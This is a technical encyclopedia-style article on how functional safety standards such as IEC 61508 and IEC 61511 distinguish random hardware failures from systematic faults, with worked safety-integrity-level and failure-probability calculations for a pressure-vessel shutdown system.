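# Random hardware failures and systematic design faults in safety standards

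## Safety functions, faults and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a plant's or machine's safety that depends on its control and protection equipment working correctly. Automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants, automatic train stops and anti-lock brakes all provide it. Engineers build such equipment to written standards. The most general is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which issues international standards for electrical technology.

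IEC 61508 and related standards divide failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a corroded spring or a burnt-out transistor, and designers must keep their rate below a numerical target. Systematic failures, which include all software failures, come from mistakes in specification, design or use. Designers must guard against them with prescribed development methods but do not have to calculate their rate. Engineers have argued for decades over whether this division is sound and how much evidence supports the numbers and the methods.

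### A sensor, a controller and a valve

A steel vessel in a chemical plant, for example, fills with gas through a feed pipe. An ordinary control system holds the pressure near 6 bar. If that system went wrong and the pressure climbed well past 10 bar, the vessel could burst. The plant therefore has a separate protection system: a pressure sensor on the vessel, a controller that reads the sensor, and a valve on the feed pipe. The controller shuts the valve when the reading passes 10 bar.

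Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* divides most protection systems into detectors, a logic solver (usually one or more computers) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. In a system that protects a pressure vessel, the vessel is the "equipment under control", and its safe state is the one with the feed shut off and the pressure below the limit. A safety function is an action that a system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. Here, it is "shut the feed valve when the pressure exceeds 10 bar". Its specification needs to state what the system must do and how likely the system must be to do it. Engineers call that probability safety integrity.

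Fault, error and failure are near-synonyms in ordinary speech but have separate meanings in this field. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in an item that can cause it to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a value that the system measures or computes and the correct value. A failure is the event in which an item stops doing what is required of it. Suppose the sensor's diaphragm has corroded (fault). The sensor now reads 8 bar when the true pressure is 11 (error), and the valve stays open when it should have shut (failure). Or suppose the diaphragm is sound, but a programmer typed a limit of 100 bar instead of 10. That fault has been in the controller since installation, but it has no effect until the pressure passes 10 bar. The controller then wrongly computes that no action is necessary, and the valve stays open. The two cases look identical from the outside, but only the first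 was caused by a part wearing out.

A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety system from doing its job, as when the valve sticks open. If the valve instead closes at 6 bar for no reason, the plant loses production but the vessel is safe. Engineers call this a spurious trip and class it as a safe failure. The class depends on the valve's duty as much as on the valve. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, quotes a 2013 ISO technical report that uses this example and classes "fail to close" as dangerous only where a safety system has to close the valve on demand. If the same valve is fitted to a cooling-water line that must stay open, the dangerous failure is for it to close.

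A valve stuck open on the feed pipe can also go unnoticed, because the valve normally stands open. Automatic self-checks catch some such faults. Bell, an engineer at the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE, the workplace safety regulator) who chaired an IEC working group on functional safety, describes a single-channel system whose self-checks might catch certain failures of the card that sends commands, but a failure of the card that takes readings would still defeat the system. Faults that the self-checks miss stay hidden until a technician runs a proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal undetected faults, or until the pressure rises and the valve does not move.

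How engineers measure the risk depends on how often the pressure rises. The high-pressure shutdown works in low-demand mode, which means it is called on no more than once a year. The first edition of IEC 61508 also required that these demands come no more than twice as often as the proof tests. The measure for this mode is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when called on. If the vessel had no separate protection, and the controller had to adjust the feed valve from second to second to keep it from bursting, the control function would work in continuous mode. A dangerous failure would then put the vessel at risk straight away, without a separate demand, so the measure would be the frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). The hourly measure also applies to functions in high-demand mode, which are called on more than once a year.

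### From a hazard to an integrity level

Designers determine how good the pressure shutdown has to be by working backwards from the accident. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the standard's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A hazard analysis starts from the risk of the equipment with no protection. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes a procedure in which analysts record, for each hazardous event, the consequences, the likelihood, the sequence of events that leads to it and the level of safety required. The gap between the unprotected risk and the tolerable risk is the risk reduction that the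 protective measures must together provide.

For the vessel the arithmetic might run as follows. HSE advises that nobody should assume a dangerous failure rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system that has not been treated as safety-related. That is about one failure in eleven years; call it one in ten. Suppose the company, looking at how many people work near the vessel, decides that it can tolerate a burst no more than once in 50,000 years. The protective measures must then cut the frequency by a factor of 5,000. One of them is an alarm, on its own sensor, that tells an operator to isolate the feed by hand. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to act correctly is one time in ten, so the alarm supplies a factor of 10 and leaves 500 for the automatic shutdown:

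required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (demand frequency × PFD of the alarm) = 0.00002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.002

The shutdown may fail at most twice in a thousand demands. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The following table gives the bands for low-demand functions, and its last column is the inverse of the PFD.

| SIL | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) | Risk reduction factor |
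|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

High-demand and continuous functions have their own table, here with the equivalent average time between dangerous failures.

| SIL | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) | One dangerous failure in about |
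|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

A PFD of 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band, so the pressure shutdown is a SIL 2 function. If the ordinary control system let the pressure run away three times in ten years instead of once, the same calculation would give 0.0007, which is SIL 3. Any guesswork in the demand rate or the tolerable risk can therefore affect the level. The calculation also assumes that the alarm and the shutdown are independent. If both took their reading from one sensor, its failure would disable both (a common cause failure), and multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong.

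The limits in the two tables are nearly equivalent for a function that faces one demand a year. With a PFD of 10⁻¹, such a function fails dangerously about once in ten years, or very nearly 10⁻⁵ times per hour, since a year has 8,760 hours. In the 1995 draft that Brazendale describes, the second table still gave its limits in failures per year and had the same powers of ten as the first.

The lowest targets that the two tables allow for a single electronic safety system are 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, however many redundant channels it contains. In the draft of the standard's third edition, IEC (2025) explains that these limits are what designers can achieve for relatively complex systems "at the present time". The 1997 draft set the same limits.

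IEC sets no figure for tolerable risk, which Brazendale calls a legal question outside the standard's scope. It also does not prescribe how to determine a SIL. Part 5 only gives example methods, some of which resemble the calculation above, while others use no numbers and have the analyst read the level off a matrix of severity and likelihood. IEC does specify that a SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. Manufacturers advertise "SIL 2" valves and controllers, but HSE warns that designers who use them must still check the complete function. For the development rigor of a single element, IEC has a separate, non-numerical grade called systematic capability.

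### Where the levels came from

SILs began in Britain in the 1980s as a way of dealing with software without using probabilities, not as the bands of failure probability shown in the tables.

Plants were then replacing hardwired relays with computers, called programmable electronic systems in the trade. HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. Jones reviewed about fifty reports of incidents on computer-controlled plant in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*. About half involved software problems, including inadequate specifications and unauthorised program changes, and only a tenth were traced to faults in computer hardware. These proportions are rough because the reports covered just a few months and the categories overlap. Brazendale later analysed 34 control-system incidents and similarly found that inadequate specification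 was the most common root cause, though he warned that the sample was too small to be statistically significant.

*The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*, by Brazendale and Lloyd, retells an accident from the period that shows the problem the regulator faced. Programmers at a chemical plant had been told that on any alarm the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound a warning. A gearbox signalled low oil just after reactant had been added to the batch, and the computer froze the controls, including the cooling water, which was at a low setting. While the operators dealt with the oil alarm, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents to the atmosphere. No component of the computer had broken, and the program ran as written. A team had carried out a formal hazard study of the reactor, but its members did not understand what went on inside the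 computer, and the programmers were unsure what "as they were" meant.

A failure rate for the computer's circuit boards would not have predicted this. The 1987 guidelines therefore classed software failure as systematic and gave designers sixteen checklists, with over a hundred questions on software. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, recalls that people thought systematic failures, especially in software, could not be treated probabilistically, and that a level of safety integrity was the alternative. Brazendale, of HSE, and Lloyd, of Admiral Management Services, were a little less categorical at the time. They outlined an HSE plan for graded software levels, each with its own development methods, and described a better level as one with a lower chance that the software would cause the system to fail. (Level 1 was then the best, the reverse of today's order.) They did not attach a number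 to that chance. The matters they listed for debate included how to match a probability of failure to a development method and whether there should be three levels or four.

The international standard introduced the numbers. Its drafts of the 1990s, under the name IEC 1508, tied each level to a band of failure probabilities for the whole safety function, while the levels continued to serve as labels for sets of software methods. "SIL 2" today therefore means both a PFD between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for the pressure shutdown and a list of recommended techniques for whoever programs its controller. The question that Brazendale and Lloyd left for debate concerns how those two meanings relate. The 2025 draft states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a designer who has met every requirement to claim the numerical target.

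### Editions and related standards

IEC began publishing the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998. By 2002 it had displaced the HSE guidelines as the basis for British designs, according to Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002). The second edition, published in April 2010, is still current. Work on a third has been slow. A committee draft went out for comment in October 2022, when Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, predicted that parts of it would make some people very unhappy. National committees voted on a revised draft between February and May 2025, and the final vote on Part 1, the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists among the changes to Part 1 a clearer separation of the SIL a function requires from the systematic capability a developer achieves, and a clarification of how the scope treats artificial intelligence.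 IEC had not published the new edition as of early December 2026. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date.

Several industries have standards of their own that make a similar division between hardware failure rates and development rigor:

- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.
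- IEC 61511 covers safety-instrumented systems in the process industries, so the designer of the pressure shutdown would mostly work from it.
- DO-178C covers software in aircraft, which it grades from A to E by the consequences of failure.
- DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware in aircraft, including programmable chips, with design assurance levels (DALs) from A to E.

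## How the standards define random and systematic failure

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines both kinds of failure. Under clause 3.6.5, a random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from one or more possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware. Under clause 3.6.6, a systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or another relevant factor can eliminate it. In the pressure shutdown, a failure caused by the corroded diaphragm is random, and one caused by the limit mistyped as 100 bar is systematic.

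*Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces both clauses with their notes. The first note to 3.6.5 explains why failures can occur at unpredictable times but at a predictable rate. Parts degrade through many mechanisms at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances make nominally identical parts last for different lengths of time. Nobody can tell when a given circuit board will fail, but the boards in a large stock fail at a fairly steady rate. According to the second note, a major difference between the two kinds of failure is that engineers can quantify the failure rate that comes from random hardware failures "with reasonable accuracy". They cannot do so for systematic failures, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

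The notes to 3.6.6 add two practical signs of a systematic failure. First, repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place. If a technician swaps the controller for an identical one, the limit will still be 100 bar. Second, an engineer can induce the failure by simulating its cause. IEC's examples of causes are all human errors in the safety requirements, in the design, manufacture, installation or operation of the hardware, or in the design and implementation of the software.

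The fourth note to 3.6.6 sorts all failures of a safety-related system into these two categories and leaves no room for a third. A note to the general definition of failure, clause 3.6.4, places random failures in hardware only and systematic failures in hardware or software. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, an essay on software statistics, draws the consequence: every software failure is systematic by definition. (The essay rejects the further inference that statistics has no place in software, since the inputs that trigger a failure may themselves arrive at random.)

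"Random" therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in statistics. In Ladkin's paraphrase, it "means that your kit breaks", and every other failure is systematic. But the definition of systematic failure also requires a deterministic link to a cause and a remedy by modification, and a failure outside clause 3.6.5 may lack one or both.

### Other standards, other wordings

The car industry's ISO 26262 drops degradation from the definition of a random hardware failure. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide for users of its safety-analysis software, defines a random hardware failure as one that may occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution. A systematic failure has a deterministic cause in development, manufacturing or maintenance, and design measures or production changes can prevent it.

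IEC 61511, for the process industries, defines a systematic failure as one that is related to a "pre-existing fault" and consistently occurs under particular conditions. In *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994, gives the example of a device that bursts into flame every time its signal reaches 20 milliamps. According to a further note, similar devices installed and maintained in the same way are likely to contain the same faults and so to fail together. As in IEC 61508, a note to the definition of failure classes every failure as either random or systematic.

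Thomas, who sits on the committees for both standards, argues in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* that dropping the word "deterministic" widened the category of systematic failure to include failures that a mistake only makes more frequent. But the new wording, "consistently occurs under particular conditions", is hardly looser than "deterministic" if read literally. Thomas also finds it too narrow in one respect, since a human slip is not a pre-existing fault. The widening seems to come mostly from manufacturers and certifiers applying the label "systematic" to fouling, freezing and vibration.

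The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary, IEC's own dictionary, contains two definitions of systematic failure. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) repeats the text of IEC 61508. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), entry 192-03-10, covers any failure that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". It has no requirement about remedies and includes the note that "not all reproducible failures are systematic". Ladkin, who briefly belonged to the committee behind the 2015 entry, attributes the mismatch partly to that committee sharing almost no members with the one for IEC 61508.

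The 2013 ISO technical report quoted in the IADC Lexicon counts human errors from inattention, stress or tiredness in routine work as random failures, and describes a systematic failure as one that occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions are met. A tired operator's slip is therefore random under the ISO report but systematic under IEC's definition, because IEC's list of causes includes human error in operating the hardware.

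### Five tests and some hard cases

The definitions combine five separate questions:

- Did the hardware degrade, or did somebody make a mistake?
- Is the moment of failure unpredictable?
- Do the same conditions bring the failure back?
- Would a change of design or procedure eliminate it?
- Can engineers predict how often it will happen?

IEC's scheme works smoothly if degradation always comes with an unpredictable moment of failure, no repetition, no remedy by redesign and a known rate, but these properties often occur separately. Thomas lists seven design errors in safety equipment, and only two make the function fail every time: an actuator too weak to close its valve against the pressure, and a design that allows the valve more time to close than the process does. The other five, including poor freeze protection and unforeseen vibration, make failures more frequent without determining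 when they happen.

The following table puts the two textbook failures of the pressure shutdown and five harder cases through all five questions.

| Case | Cause | Unpredictable moment? | Repeatable? | Removable by redesign? | Predictable rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded diaphragm | Degradation | Yes | No | Partly, with a tougher alloy | Yes |
| Limit mistyped as 100 bar | Mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by someone who knows of the fault |
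| Under-rated capacitor | Mistake, then degradation | Yes | Across the product, but not on a given day | Yes | Yes, after tests at the real voltage |
| Bad production batch | Mistake, then degradation | Yes | Within the batch | Yes, by changing the process | Hardly, until failures come in |
| Valve fouled by the process fluid | Deposits, perhaps also a poor choice of valve | Yes | Yes, over months | Often | Yes, from records of the same service |
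| Bit flipped by a cosmic ray | Neither | Yes | No | Only the effect, by error correction | Yes |
| Wrong maintenance setting | Mistake | Yes | No | Partly, by a second check | Disputed |

Each of these failures occurs at an unpredictable time. Even the mistyped limit has no effect until the pressure happens to pass 10 bar. The criterion "occurring at a random time" therefore does not distinguish between them, so the remaining four questions are needed to classify them.

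Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* gives the hypothetical example of a designer who fits a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needs a 5-volt one. The paper classes this as a systematic failure, which is correct judging by the cause and the remedy. But each capacitor would physically break down at a different time, and a life test at the actual circuit voltage would produce a credible failure rate. A bad batch is similar, except that nobody has tested the weak parts before they fail.

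The fouled valve fits IEC's notes on systematic failure, because cleaning restores it but the deposits return, as IEC expects under corrective maintenance. But fouling also resembles a random failure, since it is a gradual physical process whose frequency a plant can read from its maintenance log. The classification matters commercially because the failure rates on many certificates exclude fouling as systematic, which makes them lower than rates from the field.

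A bit flip caused by a cosmic ray fits neither IEC definition. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, replied to Ladkin that when stray photons change a bit in memory, the event is physically random but hardly degradation. The memory cell is undamaged and works again once the program rewrites it. Nobody has made a mistake either, unless leaving out error correction counts as one. Read literally, IEC's note that every failure is either random or systematic would make the flip systematic, although nobody can repeat it on demand and its rate is measurable. ISO 26262 avoids this problem because its definition of random failure requires only that the failure be unpredictable and follow a probability distribution. It also defines a transient fault as one that occurs once and then disappears, and Ansys' software gives such faults their own failure rate.

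exida's *Random versus Systematic Faults* takes up the maintenance error. exida is an American consultancy that sells safety certification, failure-rate data and design software. A well-trained technician who has done the job many times miscalibrates a level sensor, although the procedure and the paperwork are correct. exida's test is whether people, procedures and paperwork were in order. Since they were, it classes the slip as random. It then concedes that a rule requiring a second person to check the setting would help prevent the error, which would make the same slip systematic. IEC 61511 settles the matter by listing human error in maintenance among the sources of systematic failure.

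### Are all failures systematic, or all random?

Some engineers respond by treating all failures as systematic. Goble noted in a 2007 magazine column, *All failures are systematic*, that the debate had already gone on for many years. The argument is easiest to follow for computer chips, and Analog Devices explains it using the "bathtub curve", the usual plot of failure rate against age. The rate starts high because of manufacturing defects, stays low and flat through the useful life, and climbs again as parts wear out.

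Wear-out failures are systematic, because the designer made a poor choice in using components that would wear out before the product retires. Early failures are also systematic, because the factory could have caught them by burn-in, which means running new parts under stress so that the weak ones fail before delivery. Between these two periods, the failure rate is roughly constant. When engineers examine a chip that failed during this time, they may find that a wider metal track or a thicker connection between layers would have prevented the failure. If a voltage surge destroyed the chip, either the data sheet was at fault or the customer ignored it. Even errors from measurement noise can be traced to a design choice. A depth camera with 10 mm of noise will sometimes misjudge whether a person is inside a danger zone, but the designer could have bought one with 5 mm.

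The argument shows that removability alone cannot separate random failures from systematic ones, since it also applies to the corroded diaphragm, for which somebody could have specified a better alloy. But it relies on hindsight and does not account for the word "eliminate" in clause 3.6.6. A wider track or a quieter camera makes the failure less frequent but does not eliminate it. Finding the cause of one chip's failure also does not let an engineer predict which chip will fail next. Analog Devices' engineer wonders whether random failures are simply those that could be removed only through "an unpalatable design change", such as a costlier fabrication process. If so, the boundary depends on the cost of prevention and will shift as prices change.

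In the webinar *All Systematic Failures are Random*, Goble's exida colleague Stewart (2016) starts from the fact that any real failure may stop a safety system from protecting people. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee left systematic failures out of the rate calculation because it assumed that a change of design or procedure would always fix them permanently. Such changes do not always work. Systematic failures also occur under conditions that seem to arise at random, so the probability models used for random failures fit them too. exida recommends that engineers count every failure and then look for a remedy. If the remedy works, later records will show fewer failures and the rate will fall by itself.

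This is a sensible way to count failures that have already happened, but it does not account for a mistake in a new design that has not yet caused a failure. A failure rate that includes fouling by sticky liquids is also a poor guide to how the same valve will perform on clean gas. Analog Devices' engineer also questions calling failures random by default until proven otherwise, because a systematic fault is more dangerous in that every copy of the product has it. exida's advice to review each failure as well as count it partly addresses that concern.

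Marszal argues that using the mathematics of failure on demand for systematic failures in design calculations is "a fool's errand" that leads to bad decisions. Marszal stresses that the relevant clause of IEC 61511 is titled "quantification of random failure", and argues that engineers should deal with human and systematic failures through verification, validation and audits. One reason to keep the categories separate is that they respond to different remedies. A second controller in parallel protects against a burnt-out transistor, but if both controllers contain the same mistake, they will fail together.

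Thomas replies that engineers already quantify systematic failures. Their SIL calculations include an allowance for common cause failures, most of which Thomas regards as systematic, and there is a discipline for estimating the probability of human error. *Failure Conundrum*, a 2006 conference abstract, would include common cause failures in the calculation only if they are random. That is consistent with the clause's title, but it requires analysts to decide which failures are random, and this classification is the source of the problem.

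In exida's *Random vs. Systematic*, Goble describes a survey in which exida asked respondents to class sixteen example failures as random, systematic or end-of-life. Fifty-four people answered, and they did not agree unanimously on any of the examples. The result shows that disagreement is widespread but not how strong it is, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity and the third option adds another way to differ. exida also has a stake in the result, since customers complain that its failure rates are too high or too low, and Goble offers differences in classification as the main reason why competent groups publish different rates.

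Even if the survey is unreliable, excluding failures as systematic does lower the calculated failure rate. Suppose a site records twelve dangerous valve failures in 2,000 valve-years. One analyst counts them all and gets 0.006 per year. Another excludes nine as fouling or miscalibration and gets 0.0015. If the estimated PFD falls in proportion, a safety function with a PFD of 0.003 drops to 0.00075 and moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3 with no change to the valves.

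Goble also recalls that at a 1989 meeting of the American committee on process safety systems, an experienced member explained that the new standard would set out procedures to greatly reduce systematic failures. Everyone accepted that even rigorous procedures would not prevent all failures, and they called the remaining ones "random". By that definition, the technician's slip and the cosmic ray are both plainly random. However, this is one person's memory of one conversation, and IEC's 2010 text makes degradation the criterion instead.

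### What the development measures do for the numbers

Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, keeps the existing classification and asks why a safety standard that calculates probabilities should need anything besides them. The paper deals only with hardware. An engineer typically takes a failure rate from a handbook, a laboratory test or past service and applies it to new equipment somewhere else. Reliability is defined as a probability "under given conditions", so the rate is valid only if the original conditions still hold. Engineers often just assume that they do.

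An overwhelming influence may make the equipment fail at once, in which case Schäbe holds that the concept of probability no longer applies. Alternatively, the equipment may still have a failure probability, but one that differs from the handbook value. Measures against systematic failure, such as a complete specification, a thorough hazard analysis and protection against heat and electrical interference, help to prevent both problems by keeping the equipment within the conditions under which the failure rate was measured.

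Most engineers assume a constant failure rate, which is true only of the flat part of the bathtub curve. Burn-in removes the early failures, and replacing parts before they wear out avoids the late ones, so together they make the assumption roughly true. Schäbe finds a burn-in requirement in IEC 61508 for SIL 3 and 4, and in ISO 26262 for the stricter automotive levels, but no mention of it in the railway standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 or in DO-254. The railway standards, DO-254 and the part of ISO 26262 on system development do not cover ageing.

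Schäbe's example of an overwhelming influence is the high voltage that drives electric trains. If it reaches a piece of trackside equipment that has no protection against it, the equipment fails instantly, however well it did in the laboratory. It is less clear that probability stops applying. Suppose the laboratory rate is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and the traction voltage reaches the equipment once in twenty years, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour:

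actual rate = laboratory rate + frequency of contact × chance that contact destroys the equipment = 10⁻⁷ + 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 1 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The equipment fails nearly sixty times as often as the tests indicated, but it still has a failure rate. The laboratory figure was too low because the second term was never measured. Schäbe accepts elsewhere in the paper that systematic failures happen at random times, because the environment triggers them at random. Even with this correction, insulation solves the practical problem. It brings the chance of destruction close to zero, so the second term becomes negligible and the laboratory figure is valid again.

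The other example is a valve's closing spring, which will fatigue sooner if it carries more load in the plant than it did on the test bench. Everyone agrees that its failure still has a probability, but a different one. The designer can limit the load to what the tests covered, which is a measure against systematic failure, or test the spring again at the higher load, which yields a new hardware failure rate. The springs break the same way in both cases, so whether a break counts as the result of a mistake or as ordinary wear depends on which test data the designer relied on. This is also why the under-rated capacitor is so hard to classify.

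Schäbe acknowledges that this account has little support so far. Expert committees compiled the lists of measures from experience, and keeping the probabilities valid was not their main aim. Nobody has matched each measure to the condition it preserves, proved that the measures for a given SIL are sufficient, or calculated how far a remaining systematic fault could shift the computed probability. The account also does not cover the mistyped limit, which leaves the vessel unprotected even if the sensor, controller and valve all last as long as the tests predicted and the measured hardware failure rate is therefore valid.

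## Setting and calculating failure-rate targets for hardware

The pressure shutdown on the steel vessel may fail at most twice in a thousand demands, a PFD of 0.002. To show that the hardware meets this target, the designer takes a failure rate for each part from a handbook, a manufacturer's certificate or plant records, works out how long a failure is likely to stay hidden, and adds up the results from sensor to valve.

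### Failure rates and hidden failures

Engineers write a failure rate as λ and usually treat it as constant, which assumes that a working valve with ten years of service is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. The chance that a component has failed by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Engineers often quote rates for electronics in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so 2 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour is 2,000 FIT.

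Only part of this rate counts towards the PFD. Designers separate dangerous failures from safe ones, then divide each group by whether automatic self-checks detect them. Dangerous undetected failures matter most, because the plant keeps running without anyone knowing it is unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* includes in this group shutdown valves that will not close and those that leak when closed.

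Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that self-checks detect. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of workshop slides, uses as examples a controller's processor with 1,285 FIT of dangerous failures and a valve assembly with 2,500. Self-checks detect 99.6% of the processor's dangerous failures, leaving about 5 FIT undetected, but only 16% of the valve assembly's, leaving 2,100. The valve assembly's undetected rate is therefore over 400 times the processor's, although its total dangerous rate is only about twice as high.

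Coverage figures are partly a matter of judgement. IEC (1997), a draft of the standard's calculation guidance, gives the example of a circuit board with 92% coverage and 51 FIT of undetected dangerous failures. One microprocessor accounts for 48 of the 51 FIT. Its coverage is 90%, the most the draft allows for it under a table of limits based on engineering judgement. If its coverage were 80%, the board's undetected rate would nearly double.

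### One valve, tested once a year

Suppose the feed valve has a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a technician tests it every τ = 8,760 hours, or once a year. Straight after a test the valve is known to work. The chance that it has failed since then grows as λt until the next test. The PFD is the average of that chance over the interval:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2 = (2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760) ÷ 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³

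The formula divides by two because a failure may happen at any point in the year, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret the PFD as the fraction of time for which the function is unavailable. For this valve that is about 77 hours a year, averaged over many years. Most years have no failure, and the valve will typically pass about 56 yearly tests before one finds it stuck. At a site with 25 such valves, the tests should find one stuck about every two years.

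A PFD of 8.8 × 10⁻³ is within the SIL 2 band but more than four times the 0.002 that the vessel needs. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) stress in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that designers must compare the result with the original risk reduction target, not just with the SIL band. To reach 0.002 with one valve, the plant would have to test it every 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, and even then the valve would use the whole target, leaving no allowance for sensor and controller failures.

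### A second valve

The designer could instead fit a second valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow. This is a "one out of two" arrangement, written 1oo2. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the year is

PFD = (λτ)²/3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

Squaring the single-valve result would give 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low. If the technician tests both valves on the same day, their probabilities of being out of order peak at the same time, just before the next test.

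Independence is a generous assumption for two identical valves that handle the same gas and have the same maintenance crew. The usual correction is the β-factor model, in which a fraction β of each valve's failures comes from causes that disable both. The remaining failures are independent:

PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With β = 5%, the first term is 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ and the second is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the total is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. This is in the SIL 3 range, but more than 80% of the total comes from shared causes. The second valve cuts the PFD by a factor of 17, compared with 86 if the valves were independent. A third valve would hardly help, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, so the second term would stay at 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

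### Where β comes from and what it covers

The result therefore depends mainly on β. In IEC's draft, designers estimate it with a scorecard. They earn points if, for example, signal cables run separately, different people maintain each channel, or the equipment has passed tests for heat and vibration. For sensors and valves, a score under 45 gives a β of 10%, and 120 or more gives 1%. The committee had no data on common cause failures to calibrate the scorecard with, so it relied on engineering judgement.

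Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, looked for such data in about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. For shutdown valves they suggested a β of 12%, compared with 5% in the industry's 2013 handbook. At 12%, the pair of valves has a PFD of 1.1 × 10⁻³ and drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Their values for other equipment were also at least about twice the handbook's. The installations differed widely, and in certain equipment groups some had no common cause failures while others had very many. The study is still better evidence than a scorecard that isn't based on failure data.

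β covers only hardware. IEC includes a cooling fan whose breakdown overheats every channel, and also a design mistake in the hardware that all channels share. β thus brings some systematic failures into a calculation that is otherwise reserved for random ones. It does so by making them proportional to the random failure rate, a link whose justification the draft itself calls "tenuous". The committee thought that the link held in practice, probably because unreliable equipment needs more maintenance, and each repair is another chance to make a mistake. The link is less convincing for a cause such as freezing weather. If the designer buys valves with half the λ, the calculated rate of common freezing also halves, although the weather is the same.

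The draft excludes software from β because β is a fraction of the hardware failure rate and cannot reflect the complexity of a program. The β values obtained from the scorecard therefore do not account for a programming mistake that two controllers share.

### Adding up the whole function

A safety function fails if its sensors, its controller or its valves fail, so the designer adds the three PFDs. The 61508 Association's example has three pressure sensors, of which two must agree, a redundant controller and two valves, either of which is enough. Every part is tested yearly.

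| Part | PFD with perfect tests | PFD with imperfect tests and a higher sensor β |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Valves | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Total | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |

The controller is the most complex part of the system, but it contributes less than 0.2% of the total because its self-checks are very good and the calculation leaves out its software.

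The last column assumes more realistic testing. A technician who strokes and times a valve learns whether it closes, but not whether it leaks when closed. The presenter therefore assumes that the valve test finds 85% of hidden failures. The rest stay hidden until an overhaul, which the published results imply happens about every ten years. Both totals are within SIL 2, but only the first would meet the vessel's target of 0.002.

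If the plant keeps running during repairs, they can add even more to the PFD than hidden failures do. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the PFD for two redundant channels that each fail once in a million hours and take a month to repair. Hidden failures contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Disconnecting both channels whenever one needs repair adds 1.5 × 10⁻³, nearly sixty times as much.

For a function in continuous mode, a yearly test comes too late to help a single channel. The channel's PFH is its dangerous undetected failure rate, provided the system goes to a safe state whenever its self-checks find a fault. The feed valve, at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, would reach only SIL 1 in this mode.

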